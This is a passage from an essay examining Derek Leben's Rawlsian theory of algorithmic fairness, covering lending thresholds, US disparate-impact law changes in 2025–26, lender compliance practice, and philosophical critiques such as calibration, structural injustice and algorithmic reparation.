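A defender of separate thresholds could reply that the same score may indicate different chances of repayment in different groups. If a model underrates group B, so that its members repay as often at a score of 600 as group A's members do at 650, then setting the thresholds at those scores treats equally reliable people alike. This is a good argument where scores do differ in this way, but it fails for the invented lender if the lender already requires a 75% chance of repayment from everyone. Separate thresholds would then make it accept people in group B who are riskier than some it rejects in group A.

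It is legally safer to use group data when building and testing a model, but not in individual decisions. The lender could drop a feature that puts group B at a disadvantage, retrain the model or collect better records. It could also lower the threshold for everyone, but that would raise group A's approval rate too, so it would cost more and close only part of the gap. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), the main federal law against discrimination in credit, does allow special-purpose credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) proposed to stop for-profit lenders from defining such programmes by race or sex.

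### Changes in the law since April 2025

On April 23, 2025, three weeks before the book came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. Under the order, federal agencies must give low priority to enforcing laws and regulations that include it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, removed disparate impact from its fair-lending examinations that July. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles complaints about job discrimination, told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact.

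The largest change in lending is to Regulation B, the rules through which the CFPB applies ECOA. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) report in *The Fair Lending Model* that the CFPB has removed disparate-impact liability from these rules. They add that this does not settle whether ECOA itself prohibits disparate impact, and that courts have consistently found that it does.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers it, so workers and home buyers can still sue. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gives borrowers five years to bring a case, so a bank that stopped testing its models in 2026 could be defending them in 2031, under another president.

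State laws differ. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. A Texas law that took effect the same day prohibits building or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate, and specifies that disparate impact alone does not prove intent. The same hiring model could therefore violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one. Colorado passed a broader law against "algorithmic discrimination" in 2024 but postponed its start the following year. A December 2025 executive order criticised the Colorado law by name and created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

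A firm that only wants to comply struggles in these conditions, which helps Leben's case for navigation. A firm with its own principle at least has a reason to keep testing when a regulator loses interest. It may still stop, and the history of lending gives some evidence about whether firms do.

### What lenders do in practice

American lenders have had a duty not to discriminate for about 50 years, and have used algorithms for most of that time. Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside contractors from dozens of organisations about how lenders test for discrimination. They had approached more than 100 people, partly through their own professional networks. The study is valuable because compliance staff rarely talk to researchers, but those who agreed may well come from the more conscientious firms. Interviews are also better evidence of what procedures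 exist than of how much discrimination those procedures prevent.

Everyone the researchers interviewed at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a dedicated fair-lending unit. Companies outside those laws do not always have one. Many lenders first rate each model by risk and give closer scrutiny to models that affect consumers more directly. Staff then check whether each input is a protected characteristic or correlates strongly with one, and whether it is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". One participant described green, yellow and red lists of variables. Green variables have a clear and defensible relationship to credit, yellow ones need more analysis, and the firm bans red ones from its models.

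This closely resembles Leben's first steps. A lender that asks whether a variable makes intuitive sense already requires more than predictive power, and would be unlikely to put overnight phone charging on a green list. The resemblance weakens at the later steps. The riskiest models, such as those that approve loans or set their price, also go through a disparate-impact review, but firms differ widely in how they test and how hard they search for less discriminatory models. The effect of a programme often depends on competing business incentives and on how lawyers read an uncertain law.

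Black and colleagues credit the spread of these programmes mainly to supervision. Financial regulators can send examiners into a bank without waiting for a complaint, and can order it to fix weaknesses before a case reaches court. The EEOC relies almost entirely on individual complaints, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how a hiring model treated anyone else. This finding is awkward for a theory that depends on firms choosing and defending their own principles, because the firms with the most developed fairness programmes built them under supervision. The researchers also finished their interviews before the CFPB changed Regulation B, so they describe a system that the government has since begun to dismantle.

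The system had gaps even at its strongest. It covers companies that lend to consumers but not those that sell credit scores. When Bank of America refused a card to Joseph, a Californian, the bank was subject to fair-lending law, but a company that only supplied the score, as SageStream did, would not be.

Part of the variation between lenders comes from regulators. In a 2025 article in the *Yale Journal of Law & Technology*, legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky argue that regulators demand fairness without saying which kind. They begin with a court choosing among three tools for predicting which defendants are dangerous to release before trial. Option A is fairly accurate but more often overstates the risk for black and male defendants. Option B makes errors evenly across groups, but at a slightly higher rate for every group. Option C is as accurate as A and as even as B but uses much more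 sensitive personal data.

Leben's theory gives the court more guidance than a bare instruction to "be fair", though it does not make the choice automatic. Equal impact counts against option A. But if option B makes so many errors that even black and male defendants would suffer more of them than under A, Rawls's rule of priority favours A despite its bias. Option C does best on accuracy and equal impact, but it involves a loss of privacy, which the three demands do not cover.

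### The Apple Card, pricing and image generators

The Apple Card case shows that a striking comparison can prove little. Fortune (2019) reported that in November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson called the card "sexist" because his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they shared their assets and her credit score was higher. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak said his own limit was ten times his wife's. Within days, New York's financial regulator began investigating Goldman Sachs, the issuing bank, and in March 2021 it cleared the bank of the bias claims. A blog post, *Apple Card never intended to offend*, asks how to explain the dozens of women with similar stories if the card was not sexist.

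One possible explanation is that a lender assesses each spouse separately, so a woman whose husband holds the main accounts may have a thinner credit record under her own name. A model that ignores sex can then still give wives lower limits. Leben uses the case to illustrate the problem of choosing a metric, and the usual metrics do not quite fit it. A credit limit is an amount, while the equal opportunity metric counts yes-or-no decisions. An auditor could adapt the metric by comparing the average limits of men and women who repay.

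Pricing is a worse fit, because a shop sells to anyone who pays and has no qualified applicants to choose among. The AI Now Institute (2025) notes that Staples charged different online prices by zip code, and that the Princeton Review charged more for test preparation in zip codes with large Asian populations. It also mentions suspicions that ride-hailing companies charge people more when their phone batteries are low. Relevance still gives some guidance, because a higher delivery cost is a reason to charge more, while a low battery indicates only that the customer is desperate.

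ECOA and the Fair Housing Act do not cover test-preparation courses, so states have begun to write their own rules. The Consumer Federation of America's *Explaining Surveillance Pricing and Other Data-Driven Pricing Practices* (2026) reports more than 40 state bills on surveillance and dynamic pricing in 2026, and new laws in Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey.

Companies did try to make image generators fair, and the results were absurd. TIME reported that users of Google's Gemini found it hard to get pictures of white people and shared its images of racially diverse Nazis. Some critics blamed the field of AI ethics, but TIME argued that Google had misapplied the field's lessons, which include planning for foreseeable requests such as historical scenes. Leben likewise writes that Google and OpenAI were right to use fairness mitigations but "used the wrong ones".

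Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* explains how such a mitigation can work. When its researchers tested OpenAI's DALL·E 3 in 2024, the system rewrote each short request into a longer description before drawing. A request for "a group of pedestrians" could become one for a diverse group. That is reasonable for a city street, because the user hasn't specified race and the training pictures may be skewed. Adding the same words to a request for German soldiers in 1943 overrides the race that the request already implies. A better mitigation would first check whether race is relevant to the picture, much as a lender checks a variable before putting it in a model.

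## Rival views and the book's reception

The publisher's page for Leben's book carries praise from Geoff Keeling-Bhyat, a research scientist at Google who, as Geoff Keeling, criticized Leben's algorithm for self-driving cars in a 2018 chapter. Keeling's CV lists both the chapter and the Google post. He expects the book's accessible style to make it "interesting for a broad class of audiences", and recommends it to philosophers, engineers, regulators and executives, but he doesn't say whether its theory is right. His endorsement refers to the book's "proposed" style and his CV lists refereeing work for MIT Press, so the endorsement may come from a report on the book proposal.

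Scholarly reviews are scarce so far, but Leben discussed the book at length in two podcast interviews in 2025. On October 9, he told Werbach that AI ethics had earlier focused on robots, drones and self-driving cars, but that since ChatGPT, companies need recommendations they can defend. On the November 1 episode of *Bridging the Gaps*, he also discussed how to weigh urgent problems against long-term reform, as well as longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

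### Keeling's criticism and the limits of caution

When two manoeuvres tie on the lowest chance of survival, Leben's 2017 algorithm compares the next-lowest chances. Leben thought this tie-break might be his only original contribution to moral theory, but Keeling points out that philosophers and economists already knew it as "leximin".

One of Keeling's objections, which comes from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, is that Rawls's choosers divide up primary goods, while Leben's compare gambles. Survival is a primary good, but a *chance* of survival may not be. Keeling also relies on the Archimedean property, a standard axiom of rational choice under risk, which implies that a small enough chance of a terrible outcome can be worth taking. Most people would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to avoid a certain broken leg, but someone who looks only at the worst possible outcome would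 choose the broken leg.

These objections affect the book only in part. The equal opportunity metric also distributes chances, since it compares how likely qualified people in each group are to get a loan or a job. But Rawls lists opportunities among the primary goods, so Leben has a better answer here than he had for car crashes. The point about small risks matters wherever the theory relies on cautious choosers, as it does when rejecting a model that approves more people overall but gives a minority much worse odds. The demand for relevant attributes doesn't depend on the choosers being cautious.

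Rawls denied that maximin is a good general guide to choice under uncertainty. He thought it suited the original position because people there cannot estimate probabilities, have little to gain above a secure minimum, and could end up with something intolerable under another rule. The argument from caution is much stronger for parole than for credit cards, because a prisoner wrongly held for two years cannot get them back, while someone refused a credit card can apply to another bank next month.

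### Calibration as the test of fairness

Some philosophers reject the equal opportunity metric altogether. Brian Hedden, in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), imagines people who each hold a coin marked with its exact chance of landing heads, and who go into one of two rooms at random. A model reads each coin, gives the marked chance as its score, and predicts heads if the score is above 50%. The argument works with these simple numbers:

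| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | Ten marked 90%, ten marked 10% | Ten marked 60%, ten marked 40% |
| Expected heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Heads the model predicts correctly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The model fails the equal opportunity metric by 30 points, even though the base rates are equal. But it ignores the rooms and reads every coin perfectly, so it is hard to say who has been treated unfairly. It satisfies calibration within groups, because coins marked 60% land heads 60% of the time in either room. Hedden concludes that calibration is the only usual metric that could be a requirement of fairness.

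Vredenburgh (2022), in *Fairness*, a chapter of the *Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, supports the defence of calibration made in the COMPAS dispute, because a calibrated score is equally good evidence about a person whatever their group. Vredenburgh argues that the right response to algorithmic bias depends on whether it is a problem of fairness or some other problem of justice. On this view, a gap in error rates could be a serious injustice without making the model unfair.

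Both works came out before Leben's book, but they challenge the metric that best fits his theory. The best reply is that the mark on a coin is everything there is to know before it lands, while a borrower's score of 60% may only reflect what the bank has failed to find out. If group B's scores bunch in the middle because its members have short credit histories, the gap in the metric points to a problem the bank can fix, since rent records might identify good borrowers it is missing.

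Unfair scores can also be calibrated. Suppose a bank scores group A's applicants individually but gives everyone in group B the group's average repayment rate of 50%. Its scores are calibrated for both groups, but if it requires a score of 75%, it rejects everyone in group B. Hedden can agree that this is unfair, because he does not claim that calibration is enough for fairness. On Leben's theory, it is unfair because the bank ignores the income and payment history of group B's applicants.

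The coin example still applies once a lender has collected all the evidence it reasonably can. If a gap remains, the lender may have judged every applicant as well as anyone could. Leben would then have to argue that the lender owes qualified people equal chances as a matter of distribution, even though it made no avoidable mistake.

### Metrics as evidence of unfairness

The philosopher Will Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, questions the search for one correct metric. He argues that satisfying a metric is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness. Engineers treat it as necessary when they use a metric to detect bias, and as sufficient when they adjust a model until it satisfies the metric. An unequal error rate is a good reason to suspect unfairness, as a fever is a good reason to suspect illness, but a fever can have a harmless cause, and a patient can be ill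 without one.

This view makes the impossibility results less alarming. An auditor could look at several metrics and investigate the cause of each gap, just as a doctor can consider several symptoms without deciding which one defines health. The view also explains why meeting a target can be worthless, as when a lender closes a gap only by turning away creditworthy borrowers in group A.

Leben can accept much of this, because his counterfactual tests already look for the causes of a disparity. But a lender eventually has to choose a model and a cutoff, and different choices will leave different gaps. On Fleisher's account, the lender should investigate before it acts, but it still needs a principle for choosing among the remaining models. Leben could keep most of his theory by treating the equal opportunity metric as strong evidence, and the interests of qualified applicants as the reason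 it matters.

### From a society's institutions to one firm's model

A separate difficulty with using Rawls in this way is that he wrote his principles for what he called the "basic structure" of society. *Can Algorithms Really Treat Us Fairly?* (Schultz 2026) describes this structure as the constitution, the judiciary, property law, the economic system and the family. Rawls did not think that the principles apply directly inside a private association such as a church or a firm. A university, for example, does not have to distribute its professorships to benefit the least advantaged.

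Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, offers a way around this in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He argues that the basic structure now consists partly of systems that combine people and technology, and that AI increasingly shapes how those systems work. Where it does, he says, the public is owed a justification for it, and its designers must pay particular attention to the worst-off. This argument supports Leben on a risk tool used throughout a court system or a credit score that most lenders consult, but much less on a model that one furniture shop uses to decide who may pay in instalments.

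Rawls held that individuals have a natural duty to support just institutions and to help bring about ones that don't yet exist, if they can do so without too great a burden on themselves. If a just society would regulate lending, the furniture shop therefore has some reason to act as though it already did. This duty is weaker than the one Rawls places on governments, but it fits Leben's view that the burdens of fairness are sometimes unacceptable.

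The choosers in Rawls's original position also know too little to pick a model. They can't compare one that approves 50% of qualified minority applicants with one that approves 85% without knowing these rates, and Rawls denies them such estimates. He restores information in later stages, when people write a constitution, pass laws and decide cases, and choosing a lending model belongs to one of these stages. A firm that follows Rawls should therefore take its principles from the original position but not expect the people there to choose its software.

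### Whether fair models add up to a fair society

Even if every firm follows the principles, the results may not be fair overall. *Towards Just AI Systems*, a forum post that names Leben's 2017 paper among its targets, illustrates this with two students, Dana and Eli, who receive stipends in two rounds. In the first round, a committee can give Dana 2 units and Eli 5, or 2 each. In the second, it can give Dana 6 and Eli 2, or 2 each. According to the post, the difference principle requires the equal option both times, because the extra units do nothing for the worse-off student. Each student ends up with 4 units, whereas the unequal options would have given Dana 8 and Eli 7.

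The example fails against leximin, the rule Leben actually used, because leximin would break both ties in favour of the larger awards. But it works if the unequal options are changed to 1 and 5 in the first round and 5 and 1 in the second. Under leximin, each student then gets 2 units in each round, for a total of 4 instead of 6. *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness* (2024), a response to an article by Ulrik Franke, likewise argues that applying the principle locally is not enough to make a society fair.

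*Towards Just AI Systems* adds an argument about luck. It compares a lottery that pays 1, 2 or 5 units with one that pays 1, 2 or 3 at the same odds. After ten independent draws, someone with moderately bad luck has about 19.7 units from the first lottery and 18 from the second, so the more unequal lottery is better even for that person. The argument depends on the draws being independent, and the post itself notes that credit scores affect hiring, which affects insurance premiums. If the same people keep losing, their luck doesn't average out, and there is more reason to protect them within each model.

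The book relies more on equal opportunity than on maximin, and according to the post, equality at each institution produces equality overall. That is true if each institution gives both groups equal amounts, but not if it only satisfies the equal opportunity metric, which compares rates. Suppose one bank approves 90% of qualified applicants from each group and another approves 50% from each. Each group has 1,000 qualified people. If 900 from group A apply to the first bank, 900 from group B apply to the second, and the rest apply to the other bank, then 86% of group A's qualified people get a loan but only 54% of group B's do, even though both banks satisfy the metric. Only a regulator with data from both banks could find the gap, and the demands that Miller reports apply to one model at a time.

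### Other Rawlsian routes to a metric

Rawlsians also disagree about which metric to choose. Hoda Heidari and colleagues, in *A Moral Framework for Understanding Fair ML through Economic Models of Equality of Opportunity* (2019), compare what people receive from a model with what their efforts entitle them to. They interpret demographic parity as Rawlsian if everyone is equally entitled to the benefit, and equalized odds as Rawlsian if what each person is due depends on the true outcome, such as loan repayment. They link predictive parity to luck egalitarianism, which holds that people should not be worse off because of bad luck.

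This helps Leben against critics who deny that an error-rate metric could be Rawlsian. But it also makes the metric's status conditional, because a firm that uses the equal opportunity metric assumes that its recorded outcome is a fair measure of merit. If that assumption is wrong, Rawls might favour demographic parity instead.

In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-offs* (2023), Stefan Buijsman also derives a metric from Rawls's theory, but in a different way from Leben. He tells designers to identify the most vulnerable group and then choose the measure that makes the biggest difference to it. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) explains that this approach aims to raise the marginalised group's absolute welfare, so it does not require perfect equality. The paper also acknowledges that Buijsman appeals to Rawls's influence without defending the choice of Rawls's theory over others.

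Buijsman's approach can lead to different metrics in different markets. For a mortgage, the worst harm to a vulnerable group may be refusing people who would repay, which the equal opportunity metric detects. For an expensive short-term loan, the worst harm may be lending to people who then default, so the auditor should look at how many approved borrowers in each group fail to repay. Leben's theory is easier to apply because it starts from what qualified people are owed. Buijsman's takes better account of people a loan would hurt, but it requires comparing the two harms before choosing a metric.

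Neither route covers everything that Rawls meant by justice. *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) treats fairness as one part of justice and notes that Rawls's theory has two other principles besides fair equality of opportunity. A hiring model might select perfectly among applicants for jobs that pay too little to live on, or it might depend on surveillance that violates applicants' basic liberties. Leben's demand for minimum accuracy doesn't address either problem.

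### Prediction and freedom

Schultz, who doesn't mention Leben, raises a more radical objection. Rawls regards citizens as free because they can form and revise their own idea of a good life, and because they can make claims on others in their own right. Using an algorithm to make decisions about them treats them as predictable. If a court denies bail because a tool estimates a 75% chance that the defendant will flee, Schultz asks in what sense the court has treated that person as free. Having a human make the decision doesn't help if the score is their only reason.

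The objection is too broad if it rules out all prediction. Parole boards have always predicted what prisoners will do, and a bank can refuse to lend to someone with ten recent defaults without denying that they could change. Schultz accepts that a decision may be fair if someone can give independent reasons for it. Leben's theory partly supplies these reasons, because it requires relevant attributes and counterfactual explanations.

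Schultz's objection is stronger when the defendant has done nothing to justify a higher risk score. If a tool raises someone's score because their neighbours were often arrested, the increase isn't based on any conduct that person could answer for or change. Equal treatment would exclude that input even if it improved the prediction. Leben's theory therefore addresses part of Schultz's concern, but it can't satisfy someone who thinks a statistical forecast should never decide a person's liberty.

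### When the records mismeasure "qualified"

Even complete records can be wrong about who was qualified. Suppose a firm trains a promotion model on managers' past ratings of 100 men and 100 women. In each group 60 people are qualified, but the managers recognised all 60 of the qualified men and only 40 of the qualified women. The model promotes 54 men and 36 women, all of whom had good ratings. According to the records, it has promoted 90% of the qualified people in each group, but it has actually promoted only 60% of the qualified women, compared with 90% of the qualified men.

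A better model could even look worse in an audit. If it promoted 54 of the 60 good women, chosen at random, about 36 would have good ratings and 18 would not. The audit would count those 18 as mistakes, so the model would appear to be right about every man it promoted but only two-thirds of the women. No adjustment based on the same ratings can reveal the problem, because the adjustment would be judged by those ratings too.

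Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues report a real case in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). American hospitals were choosing patients for extra care with a model that predicted the cost of each patient's care and used it as a measure of illness. Hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. The scores predicted costs about equally well for both races, so a check of calibration against costs would have found little wrong. The researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

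Leben's purpose test works well here if a firm applies it to the outcome as well as the inputs. The programme existed to help sick people, so illness was the qualification and cost was only a predictor of it. The researchers could correct the mistake because they had medical records that measured illness separately. A parole board, which has only arrests and convictions to work with, often has no such independent measure, so it can't know how far to trust the equal opportunity metric.

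### Repair and structural injustice

Some critics think fairness is the wrong aim, so correct records would not satisfy them. In *The Injustice of Fairness*, Davis and Williams argue that efforts to make algorithms fair keep failing, and propose replacing these efforts with "algorithmic reparation". They had set out the idea in a 2021 article with Michael Yang, where they objected that fairness methods assume society already rewards merit and treat discrimination as a fault to neutralise. A reparative approach would mean building systems to undo the harm of past discrimination, and abandoning a system where necessary.

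The case for this is strongest when a gap in qualifications is real but unjust, for instance because a town underfunded one neighbourhood's schools for decades. The equal opportunity metric leaves such a gap in place. The gap is unjust under Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity, but *A Theory of Justice* mostly describes a society whose members comply with just principles. Rawls assigned compensation for past injustice to a separate part of the theory, which he left largely undeveloped.

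Davis and Williams argue against the fairness approach in general, which includes Leben's. He could reply that an individual employer can't easily repair the damage done by a town's schools, and that hiring people who can't yet do the job may harm them as well as the firm. He could add that publicly funded training or outreach would be better. Leben's discussion of algorithmic affirmative action also shows that he is willing to question today's distribution of advantages. But if governments fail to repair the damage and each firm waits for someone else to act, people from the underfunded schools remain excluded.

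In *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young disputes the claim that a firm bears no responsibility if it did nothing wrong. She describes Sandy, a single mother who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy spends her savings on a car to commute to her job, finds a flat, and then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She faces homelessness although nobody has treated her illegally or even unkindly. Young calls this structural injustice and holds that everyone whose actions contribute to such a process shares a responsibility to change it, whether or not they are to blame.

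Suppose the landlord used a screening model that met all of Leben's demands. The deposit is plausibly relevant to whether a tenant can pay, and the model might select the same share of qualified tenants from every group. Sandy isn't qualified by the landlord's standard, so the metric wouldn't count her, and an auditor wouldn't find her problem in the model's error rates. Changing the result would require cheaper housing, better public transport or a limit on deposits.

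Young agrees with Rawls that justice concerns the structure of society, but she doesn't think a few major institutions can be separated from the everyday actions that sustain it. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990) she also criticised theories that treat justice mainly as a matter of distribution, because they neglect who has the power to make decisions. Atoosa Kasirzadeh brought this criticism to algorithms in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (2022). Applied to Leben's theory, this criticism raises the question of who decides what a lending model is for and which attributes are relevant. Leben leaves these decisions to the firm and asks it to explain them openly.

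The original position is meant to make such choices answerable to everyone affected, but it relies on a company's staff to imagine what other people would accept. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that people who agree on an abstract idea of fairness can still disagree about how to put it into practice, so even well-meaning staff may get this wrong. *Towards Just AI Systems* recommends giving affected communities permanent channels for reporting failures and demanding changes. Leben's theory could incorporate this without changing its principles. For example, a bank would have better evidence of what people behind the veil of ignorance might accept if it asked rejected applicants which attributes they thought relevant, instead of consulting only its own lawyers.
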